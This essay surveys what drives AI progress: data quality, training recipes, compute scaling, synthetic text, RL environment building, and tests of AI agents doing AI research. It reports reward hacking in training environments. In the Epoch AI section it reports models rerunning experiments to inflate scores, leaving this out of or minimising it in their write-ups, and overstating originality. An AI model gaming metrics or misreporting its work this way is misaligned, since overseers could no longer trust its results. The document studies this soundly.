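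The two effects overlap, and the credit for the overlap depends on which change comes first. If each multiplier describes a change from the 2019 starting point, switching to the new data first gives a factor of 12.0, and the new recipe then multiplies that by only about 1.25. Switching to the new recipe first gives a factor of 3.7, and the new data then multiplies that by about 4. The total is 15 in either order, and data contributes more in both.

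### What small training runs miss

A 15-fold gain is much smaller than the 700-fold fall that Cunningham and colleagues reported for matching GPT-2. Patel and Han give several reasons why their figure could be too low and why the split between data and recipes could differ in the largest models.

Their tests favor models trained on some kinds of text over others. Models trained on The Pile, an open dataset that mixes web pages with scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, did worse than those trained on the much smaller OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because patents and code do little to help a small model answer questions in everyday English. The same effect could inflate the scores for a dataset like UltraFineWeb, whose makers selected pages for their expected effect on performance. Part of the 12-fold gain may therefore come from a closer match between the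 text and the tests, as Millidge had said of Qwen3.

The experiment also left out improvements to tokenizers, which split text into the pieces a model processes, and improvements that make a finished model cheaper to run. Patel and Han mainly tuned the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network, so some recipes may not have performed at their best.

The experiment's most important omission may be work that makes large training runs possible. As networks grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out and communication between chips can slow everything down. Much research on models has gone into solving these problems. Most of them do not arise in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so the experiment does not measure the benefit of solving them. It shows that newer recipes do not make small models much better, but it does not show whether today's largest models could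 exist without those recipes.

Good data might also matter less in a large model, which has enough capacity to learn from both good and bad text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared raw random samples of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, with versions passed through standard filters. Small models learned more from the filtered text. But with a 670-million-token sample, models of 330 million parameters or more did best on the raw text if they trained on it enough times. A strict filter leaves so little text that a model soon learns all it can from it.

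Large enough models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order. Mohri and colleagues think such documents still show which words belong together, such as "France" and "Paris".

This supports Patel and Han's caveat, but the crossing point is far beyond current training budgets. Mohri and colleagues project that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their archive would beat training on a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOPs, which is 2,000 times the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ they estimate for the largest pretraining runs. Filtering probably still helps any model that a developer can train today. Patel and Han's largest budget was 50 million times smaller than those pretraining runs, so we can't assume that their data gain would be the same size at that scale.

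### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the result does not necessarily favour the data and feedback account over the automated search account. Many past improvements in pretraining data look like work that automated researchers could do by repeatedly selecting different text, training a model on it and testing the model. If so, progress in data could speed up a lot once AI systems can do research. Patel and Han agree that their findings are compatible with this.

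The reply is convincing for filtering. A classifier that selects web pages is software, and a program can score it by training a small model on the pages it selects. An AlphaEvolve-style search could therefore look for better classifiers without needing human experts to write new text. However, Mohri and colleagues found that filters that perform best at small scale can do worse than others at large scale, so a search based on small tests could keep choosing filters that are too strict. Checking its choices would take larger, more expensive runs. Greenblatt's point also applies less well to data that nobody has collected yet, such as records of how people do particular jobs.

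### Compute as a third candidate

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, looked for the source of the gains in training methods. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team tried to account for that figure by measuring the gains from individual inventions.

They first replaced the components of a small Transformer (3.6 million parameters) one at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. For example, an older way of encoding the positions of words needed 1.44 times as much compute as a newer one, and an older activation function, the simple formula that a network applies to its internal signals, needed 1.17 times as much as its replacement. Different learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. Even with the switch to the Transformer from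 the LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that came before it, the combined gain was only 7.9-fold, as described above.

That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so Gundlach and colleagues tested whether some gains grow with compute. They trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes and fitted each set of results to the formula

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α).

L is the loss, C is training compute, and 1.9 is an estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach on that text. A sets the starting height of the curve, and α sets how quickly extra compute lowers the loss. They found α = 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, which means that every tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one loss level, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

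Extending the curves to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs gave a total gain of about 3,360 over the LSTM, from three sources:

- The change from LSTMs to early Transformers gave a factor of 352.
- A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it reads gave 3.7. Developers had followed a 2020 analysis that recommended large models and relatively little text, until a 2022 analysis showed that the two should grow together.
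- Everything else gave 2.6. This includes a factor of 2, taken from other papers, for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token.

The gains from the first two sources grow with compute, and they make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural scale for factors that multiply. In a small training run of 10¹⁶ FLOPs, though, all the progress since the LSTM might amount to only a 20-fold gain.

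Growth in compute is a third possible source of efficiency gains. When the Transformer was introduced in 2017, it was already about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the compute budgets then in use. Its lead kept growing without further invention because developers kept training larger models. In yearly statistics, that growth looks like a steady stream of new algorithms. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with figures from the first version of Gundlach's paper. In those figures, the total gain up to 2025 was 21,400-fold as budgets rose, but would have been only 155-fold with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

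The size of a gain also depends on the model used for comparison. A series of ever larger Transformers with mixture-of-experts designs becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but shows no yearly progress relative to ordinary Transformers, because its advantage over them stays at a factor of 2.

These are long extrapolations from small experiments. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs, five orders of magnitude below the budgets in the headline figures. If the gap between the two values of α were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, rather than 3,360-fold, even if the curves still matched the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOPs. But the two changes whose effects grow with compute would still account for most of the gain.

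Gundlach and colleagues also held the data fixed, training every model on the same collection of web text. They relied on other papers for the effect of better datasets, which they put at no more than threefold and left out of the total. Their experiment therefore could not have found a large gain from data. Patel and Han's could not have found the two big gains from method, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer and they gave every recipe the best balance between model size and amount of training text. The results broadly agree where the experiments overlap. Gundlach and colleagues found that four refinements to the original Transformer saved only a factor of 1.33 in small models, and Patel and Han found a modest factor of 3.7 for whole recipes.

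Epoch AI notes that models improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little, so compute cannot explain all of the progress. Better data explains that year's improvement more easily. Epoch AI thinks data and scale both matter, but is not sure that together they account for the measured progress.

The finding mostly counts against the automated search account. A software intelligence explosion has to happen without extra hardware, so it could not rely on gains that appear only when compute budgets grow. Forethought says that if holding training compute constant halved the pace of progress, this could very plausibly prevent an explosion. Methods that work best at large scale are also hard to discover in small experiments. The Transformer's advantage, for example, would look unremarkable in a tiny run. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the opposite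 problem, that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

Forethought's notes on Gundlach's paper also include an opposing argument. If each rise in compute brings new methods within reach, the past may be a poor guide to what remains undiscovered. Automated researchers with far larger computers than today's might find improvements that no one could have noticed before. This is possible, but there can be little evidence for it yet.

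### How much human text is left

Most of the data gains in Patel and Han's experiment came from better selection of pages from the same web scrapes. Such gains cannot continue forever, because selection adds no new text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that people have published the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, with a 90% chance that the figure lies between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes low-quality text and allows for training models on the same text several times.

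They gave an 80% chance that developers would be using the whole stock by some point between 2026 and 2032. For models with the best balance between model size and amount of training text, the stock would support a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, which they expected in 2028. But developers often train a smaller model on more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The text would run out in 2027 with five times the usual amount of training for a model's size, and in 2025 with a hundred times.

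Published figures suggest that developers have not reached the limit. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its 2026 model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens. The largest figure in the *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker*, a table of open models up to February 2026, is roughly 40 trillion, for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Both are little more than a tenth of the estimated stock, although some of the most advanced developers publish no figures.

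Good text is scarcer than these numbers imply, so developers can run short of it while they still have plenty of other text. One widely used filter keeps only 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens in the archive that Mohri and colleagues studied.

Villalobos and colleagues expected progress to continue after the text runs out. Developers could keep making models larger without training them on more text, which might help as much as another hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off. After that, they would need to train models on other kinds of data, find methods that learn more from less text, or have AI systems write new text.

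### Text that AI systems write

Developers have already turned to AI-written text. According to the tracker, Meta used none to pretrain the largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024. But the American company Arcee trained Trinity Large, a model from November 2025, on 17 trillion tokens, and its data supplier generated over 8 trillion of them with AI. Usually, a language model rewrites an existing web page in a more useful form, such as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers.

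Rewriting training text can save a lot of compute. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that models trained on its rewritten text learned up to 7.7 times as fast as models trained on open web data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), a Meta study of over 1,000 models, found that when there was plenty of data, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on ordinary web text alone. Models trained only on rewritten text learned no faster than those trained on ordinary web text, and models trained only on textbooks that an AI system had written from scratch did clearly worse.

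Kang and colleagues also looked for model collapse, the decline that theory predicts when models learn from the output of other models. They saw no sign of it with rewritten text, but did see the predicted pattern with invented textbooks. Their experiment covered only one generation of models, and the theory is mainly about what happens over many.

Estimates of speed-ups like these can leave out the compute used to train and run the model that writes the data. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute, but only because BERT already existed. Counting only the small model's compute makes software progress look faster than it was.

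Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, count the compute used to generate the rewritten text, but not the compute used to train the external model that wrote it. They trained models with different shares of rewritten text to find which share gave the best results for each total compute budget. For general web text, the best share rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to a predicted 32% at 10²² FLOPs, partly because rewriting takes less compute relative to training as the trained model grows. They based the 32% prediction on runs at least 33 times smaller, then tested four shares at 10²² FLOPs and found that 32% did best.

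The trained model also predicted text better than the model that had done the rewriting on 10 of 16 sources, with about a tenth of that model's training compute, although it was slightly worse on average. For mathematics and code, the best share of rewritten text was 100%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rewriting model had learned from special collections of mathematics and code, and the ordinary text in the experiment contained less of either. Some of the benefit therefore came indirectly from the human data in those collections.

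A second experiment removed that advantage. Roberts and colleagues trained a model on 5 billion tokens of human text, then had it rewrite the same text for a new model of the same size. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the original text alone got worse after three passes. Adding the rewritten text beat the best run on human text alone at every size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters. At this scale, expanding a small dataset this way works better than repeating it, which answers a question Patel and Han had raised a month earlier.

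A shortage of human text therefore need not stop pretraining, and AI systems can do much of the work of rewriting existing text to produce more training data. No one has yet shown how far this can extend the supply. These experiments used small models and a single round of rewriting, and the rewritten pages were originally written by people.

Forethought thinks improvement will get harder at what it calls the human-quality ceiling, roughly the best data that developers can get from human experts and their work. So far, filtering and rewriting have raised ordinary text towards that level. To go beyond it, an AI system would have to produce better examples than any it had learned from, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time. Forethought expects this to cause a one-time slowdown as AI passes the ceiling. Even if every later step took 50% longer than it otherwise would, each could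 still be shorter than the one before. Forethought notes that data in many areas is already close to the ceiling, and that if progress there has not slowed, the effect may be small.

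## Reinforcement learning environments and who builds them

Reinforcement learning needs a supply of tasks, much as pretraining needs text. Developers could start from the whole web for text, but Kourabi and Patel (2026) write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that no comparable stock of tasks exists and that developers have to build most of them from scratch. (Patel here is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis.) If only people can build good tasks, expert labour will limit how fast AI improves, but if AI systems can build them, automated research will produce the tasks too.

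### Inside an environment

Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of the Airbnb website. It has four parts:

- The task is an instruction, such as to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a certain city on certain dates.
- The simulated tools are the copied website, with its own listings, prices and filters, and the actions open to the model, such as clicking a button or typing in a box.
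- The grader is a program that compares the model's final answer with the correct one.
- The reward is the grader's score, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A copy of an application like this can support hundreds of tasks. Coding environments are cheaper to set up, and each often contains a single task.

During training, the model attempts the same task several times. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), which trained a model to write programs that a checker can prove correct, used 16 tasks in each round and eight attempts at each, so the checker ran up to 128 times a round. With eight attempts, a round on the Airbnb task would go like this:

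1. The model makes eight separate attempts. Its choices are partly random, so one attempt might set every filter correctly while another forgets the dates.
2. The grader scores the eight answers. Suppose two are right.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The average here is 0.25, so the two successes get +0.75 and the six failures get −0.25. (The usual version also divides by the spread of the rewards.)
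4. The program adjusts the network to make the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. This is common on hard tasks: a model that succeeds on 2% of attempts will fail all eight about 85% of the time, but will fail 64 in a row only 27% of the time. Several people Barber and Denain consulted therefore wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Tasks that the model nearly always solves teach it little for the same reason, so a developer might drop a task once the success rate reaches about 70%.

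Even a well-chosen task teaches the model little for the computing it uses. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* contrasts this with pretraining, where the model can learn from every token. In reinforcement learning, the model may produce thousands or millions of tokens before it gets a grade, and a right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit of information. If the grade is wrong, all the computing used to get it goes toward making the model worse.

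### Why graders are hard to write

Barber and Denain's sources most consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the mark of a good environment. In one kind of coding task, for example, the model has to fix a bug in a copy of a real project. If the copy includes the project's later history, the model can look up the real fix. It might also find the fix on the internet. Builders rarely anticipate all such loopholes, so closing them takes many rounds of testing.

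Training rewards a cheat that passes the grader as much as a real solution, so the model becomes more likely to produce either. Developers also save records of past attempts and use them in earlier stages of training for later models, so a faulty grader could put examples of cheating into the next model's training data.

One defence against reward hacking is to grade the method as well as the result. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* that Plato, a company that builds simulated workplaces, checks whether the model followed the rules to reach its answer. Models had become less prone to reward hacking in the year before Barber and Denain wrote, but the people they interviewed still treated it as a top priority.

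A grader can also be accurate but measure too little, since code that passes its tests may be badly designed. A slide deck or legal memo may have no test, so developers often have a second language model score the work against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must contain. Kourabi and Patel found in January 2026 that people still wrote most rubrics.

Some tasks are broken. If a model never succeeds, the task may be very hard, or a flaw such as a missing button may make it impossible. One founder's answer was to have another person try the task without seeing the solution, which adds to the cost.

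### The market

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That is a lot for an industry made up mostly of small start-ups, but Barber and Denain compare it with the roughly $19 billion that forecasts gave for OpenAI's research compute in 2026. Prices from around the start of 2026, which come from their sources and from Kourabi and Patel, were as follows:

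| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Single task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Supply contract | six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 start-ups selling environments, most of them with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. OpenAI had bought hundreds of website copies. Anthropic used more than a dozen suppliers and was often a new company's first customer, probably hoping that competition would lower prices. Google needs fewer copies than its rivals because it owns Gmail, Docs and Sheets. The laboratories also build environments themselves, and one founder told Barber and Denain that they were building substantially more of them than before.

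The largest suppliers began by providing human experts. One of them, Mercor, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI model developers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic"; Qiezi 2026) takes these figures from a financial document that The Information had seen. Not all of this money paid for environments, since Mercor also sells evaluations and expert feedback. In July Mercor agreed to buy Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise on. In November Mercor's chief executive announced that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

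Investors have also backed smaller companies. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July, partly from people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Halluminate, which builds simulations of financial work, has nine employees. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, said that four of the five leading closed-source American laboratories are customers and that annualised revenue has reached the mid-eight figures (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*).

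Wu also said that Halluminate has to roughly double the complexity of its environments every six to eight months, because the best model learns nothing more from an environment it has mastered. If people have to add that complexity, the cost of each environment could rise quickly.

Barber and Denain's sources saw other obstacles as more serious than a lack of experts. One founder said that managing experts and checking their work is hard, but finding them "isn't that hard." A researcher worried about how to tell whether contractors were writing tasks themselves or having language models write them. Another founder could have sold more tasks but couldn't produce them any faster at the quality customers wanted. The shortage is of supervision more than knowledge, which makes automatic checking valuable.

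### Mechanize's case that tasks are the scarce input

In mid-2025, the three founders of Mechanize argued in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that the supply of tasks was holding back reinforcement learning (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compared reinforcement learning with language models before GPT-3, when each task needed separate training. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could handle many new tasks after seeing a few examples. The founders expected that training on thousands of varied environments would bring a similar change to reinforcement learning.

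Barnett and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to estimate how many tasks this would take. Its developers trained it on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person working without a break would need about six years to do them all. This stage of training used about 6 × 10²³ FLOPs. A run a thousand times larger, similar in size to the pretraining of leading models, would need about 6,000 years' worth of tasks if developers reused each task as often as before. They rounded this to 10,000 years and warned that only the order of magnitude was likely to be right.

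Barnett and colleagues proposed "replication training", in which a model rebuilds existing software, so people would not have to spend 10,000 years writing the tasks. Each task consists of a detailed specification and the original program. The model writes its own version, and the grader checks whether the two behave identically. A first task might be a small encryption tool, and later ones could be websites, professional software or games. Replication training would use existing software much as pretraining uses existing text. It would reward a model for reading instructions closely, noticing its own mistakes and working accurately throughout a long project.

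The proposal solves part of the grading problem, because the original program defines the right answer. But someone still has to write tests that cover everything the program does. Barnett and colleagues admit that this takes substantial engineering and that copying a program exactly is an unusual programming task. They doubt that it would teach a model to manage a project or plan work outside software, so they see it as an interim step toward some later method.

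Two months later they turned from the number of tasks to their quality. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) calculated what it costs to train on one task. They expected a typical attempt to reach 500,000 tokens within a year, and took the $15 per million tokens that customers paid for the model Grok 4 as the value of the computing:

- One attempt costs 0.5 × $15 = $7.50.
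- A training run with 64 attempts costs 64 × $7.50 = $480.
- Using the task in five runs costs 5 × $480 = $2,400.

An expensive reinforcement learning task can be a better purchase than a cheap one because the developer also pays to train a model on it. If training costs $2,400 per task, the total is $2,500 for a $100 task and $4,400 for a $2,000 task. The second task's price is 20 times as high, but its total cost is only 1.76 times as high, so it is better value if the model learns more than 1.76 times as much from it. Erdil and colleagues predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task and turn away from tasks produced in bulk by software or low-paid contractors.

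Mechanize sells environments, so it would profit if laboratories followed this advice, and both essays end with an invitation for engineers to apply for jobs. The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show that paying more for a task makes it proportionally better. The argument also depends on the assumption that cheap tasks are bad, which is less clear if software can check them.

### Greenblatt's objections

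Greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, disagreed with some people's expectation in 2025 that AI would leap ahead once laboratories replaced their poor environments with good ones. He argued that better environments had already contributed a substantial part of the progress since late 2024. The trend in AI progress is the sum of many such advances, each of which seems enormous to the people working on it. Further improvements to environments would therefore help keep progress on its existing path, and progress would slow without them.

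Reinforcement learning environments could cause a jump in AI progress only if laboratories had neglected them until then and they were a much better use of money than the laboratories' other spending. Greenblatt found little public evidence of either, though he did think environments mattered. OpenAI spent perhaps $30 billion in 2025. A company with that budget could spend $1.5 billion on environments by giving them a twentieth of it, and even $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each.

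Greenblatt agreed with the direction of Mechanize's cost argument but thought it overstated what laboratories would soon spend on an average environment, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. He gave three reasons in the comments below his post. Customers pay perhaps three times what the computing for their tokens costs the developer. Many tasks are small and need far fewer than 500,000 tokens. Laboratories have a well-established process for buying more chips but can't quickly find ways to spend ten times as much on environments, so he expected them to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on compute for reinforcement learning.

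Under the first objection alone, the compute cost per task falls from $2,400 to $800. To be worth buying, the $2,000 task then has to teach the model 3.1 times as much as the $100 task, instead of 1.76 times. If the laboratory also spends only a tenth as much on the task as on the compute, it will pay about $80. The market price of $200 to $2,000 is between that $80 and Mechanize's figure of a few thousand dollars. This comparison does not quite settle the matter, because Greenblatt was talking about the average environment, including those that laboratories generate in bulk, and he accepted that some very good ones would cost as much as Mechanize said.

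### Can models build the environments?

Greenblatt also considered whether AI systems might soon build good environments for themselves and so speed up their own training. He expected the change to be gradual, because AI systems would help people build mediocre environments well before they could build good ones alone. He guessed that an engineer needs a few days to make a good new class of environment, and that AI systems would be reliable enough at tasks of that length in about three years.

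Developers had already automated much of the work of building coding environments. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which began with 450,000 proposed changes to public software projects. A language model wrote instructions for installing each project, and a program then ran the project's tests. The program kept a task only if at least one test failed before the human programmer's fix, every failing test passed after it, and no other test broke. After this and other filters, 21,336 tasks remained, about one for every twenty proposed changes. DeepSeek used a similar number of tasks from the same kind of source to train its V3.2 model.

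In a related method, SWE-smith, a language model creates the tasks by adding bugs to working code. A program confirms that each bug makes at least one existing test fail, and the model being trained then has to fix the bug. This yields far more tasks per project than relying on mistakes programmers have made, although people wrote the projects and the tests.

Environments that a model invents from nothing are much less reliable. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had language models generate 500 websites for training agents, with 6,842 tasks. The sites looked plausible but had an average of 12.4 defects each, such as dead links and prices that differed between pages. Only 48.6% of the tasks were possible. A laboratory researcher similarly complained to Barber and Denain that "everyone" gets an AI to build "a buggy website which isn't useful".

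Zhang and colleagues then automated the checking. Their system converts each site into a list of pages, links, database records and permitted changes. Programs test whether every page is reachable and every record is valid, while other checkers look for contradictions and missing steps. The system repairs defects starting with those that cause others, and stops when it has found a working path through every task. The grader checks the site's database instead of the text on the page, so an agent gets credit for placing an order only if the order exists in the database.

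After repair, 94.8% of tasks were possible, and agents trained on the repaired sites did better, including on three established tests the researchers had not generated. At Mechanize's figure of $2,400 of compute per task, training on 1,000 raw tasks would waste over $1.2 million on impossible ones, compared with about $125,000 after repair. Zhang's agents were small and far cheaper to train, but the share of spending wasted would be the same. Software checks therefore address part of Mechanize's case against cheap tasks.

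Generating environments automatically can be extremely cheap. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compared four ways of generating tasks for agents that work at a computer's command line. To produce 100 environments that passed verification, each method needed 194 to 210 candidates and 2.27 to 2.88 million tokens. At $15 per million tokens, that is about 34 to 43 cents per accepted environment, hundreds of times less than the price of the cheapest tasks on the market. This estimate excludes the cost of running the checks and designing the system. The experiment compared machine-made tasks only with one another, so it can't show whether agents learn as much from a 40-cent task as from one written by an expert.

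Other systems try to avoid creating bad tasks instead of discarding them. Earlier generators usually wrote a task and then checked whether anyone could solve it. *AutoGym* (2026) starts from a blueprint instead, and its tasks cover a wide range of difficulty, including some that remain hard for leading models, a property Halluminate has to keep renewing. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) also generates the graders, so nobody has to write one for each task. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, treats building environments as a separate milestone. The last stage it describes is environments that keep changing in response to agents' actions.

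Developers now use such methods in full-sized models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, presents six open models and releases the software that produced their training data, including several programs that generate tasks. The largest model ranked first or second among five comparable open models on most coding and agentic tests, and was weakest in expert-level science. These rankings reflect everything that went into the model, so they are weak evidence of the effect of the generated tasks alone.

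All these successes depend on a program being able to check whether a task is sound, for example by running a test suite before and after a repair, or by searching a website for a path to the checkout. Much professional work cannot be checked this way. In August 2026 Halluminate tested seven leading models on 88 tasks involved in examining a company before buying it. Working deal professionals wrote and reviewed the tasks, basing them on real transactions. One task required revising a contract to match 160 files, 21 emails and notes from four meetings, in which the terms kept changing. The best model averaged 51%. A model could generate a similar set of documents, but a program could not easily confirm that an experienced lawyer would accept the answer key.

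The suppliers' accounts also suggest that AI laboratories still need human experts. Mercor pays its experts, who are mostly contractors, about two thirds of its revenue, which would be roughly $410 million for the first half of 2026. Foody leaves out these payments when he reports that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, and extrapolates from this to economic growth of nearly three times the usual rate. Laboratories with the best models would hardly pay for so much human work if those models could already replace it. But some of that work may be the kind of supervision that software is beginning to take over, and the market's growth doesn't show how long the need will last.

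Environments for code and simple web tasks are already partly a product of automated research, and more compute can produce more of them. For work that only practitioners can judge, experts still limit how fast environments can be built. Models could get around this limit if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to such work, but the early evidence is mixed. Mathematics problems are among the easiest tasks to make and grade, but one founder told Barber and Denain that training on them transfers less well to other abilities.

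## Automated AI researchers, tested outside and measured inside the laboratories

Building training environments is only part of AI research, and the automated search account depends on AI systems that can do all of it, from having an idea to showing that it works. Two outside groups tested whether AI agents could do this in 2026, and both found that the agents fell far short of human researchers. But measurements from inside Anthropic and OpenAI that year suggest that AI was already speeding up research a great deal.

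### Epoch AI's test of invention

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI can invent a training method, which Epoch AI calls InnovationEval. The test takes a good method that people have recently published and asks models trained before it appeared to come up with something equally good. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique used after pretraining in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Any new method with a similar benefit would have counted, so the models did not have to rediscover SDPO.

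Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time each, worth thousands of dollars. The models had no internet access, so they could not look up the answer. Each had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop. The outcome can be written as a share of the human gain:

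share = (S_model − S_old) / (S_SDPO − S_old)

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only changes within the task's scope, the share fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. When they struggled to make progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If chance typically moves a score by one point, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than the method is. Transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model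 in training), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up omitted them. Both also described their methods as more original than they were.

This matters for the automated search account because a person has to check every result that an agent might have inflated. If checking takes nearly as long as running the experiment, the agent saves little time.

Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished the write-up, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch AI could therefore test whether they were able to use the method, but not whether they would have invented it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of all with a partial copy of SDPO. Its account never mentioned SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper.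 None of these attempts matched the original, so the models had trouble implementing a known idea as well as finding a new one.

Any test like this soon stops being useful, because each new generation of models will have been trained on the paper that the last one had to match. The test is also demanding. SDPO is a published success, and many human projects fail, so an ordinary researcher with the same budget might also have fallen well short. The test covers only one method in one area of machine learning, which is a small sample.

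### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided the problem of known answers by taking their questions from two papers that were not yet public. One, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other, from a team that included University of Toronto researchers, was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data no longer resembles their training data. An agent received each question, and the teams then graded its work as if they were reviewing for a leading conference.

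The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in a general-purpose program called OpenClaw. For each paper, it had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 for model calls, separate credits for GPUs and full web access.

The agent did all the engineering. It reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People stepped in only to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The agent did better than Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators had predicted. Nine of the eleven who answered had expected it to get stuck on errors it could not resolve.

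The papers were poor. The authors gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent's first hypotheses were sensible and close to the authors' own, but it tested them on small datasets it had picked by hand or made up, got weak negative results and dropped them. It began with its most ambitious idea each time, so whenever it dropped an idea too soon, it moved on to a less interesting one. On the personas question, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

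The agent could also send drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of itself that saw only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, although it needed better data or a fresh start. It finished both projects with more than half of its model budget unspent.

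Kirgis and colleagues point out that if AI can judge research better than it can produce it, developers could use AI reviewers as graders in reinforcement learning. Research judgement would then be another skill trained with tasks and feedback, which would fit the data and feedback account. But both papers in the experiment were bad, so we can't tell whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

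Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Their agent dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This may be because Epoch AI's models had a metric to increase, and rerunning an experiment is an easy way to increase it.

The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers had their own favoured answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent program produced nearly all the same failures, so OpenClaw probably did not cause them. The more important limitation is that nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of the work on leading models is open-ended in this way. Much of it may be improving a known score, which agents do much better.

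### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

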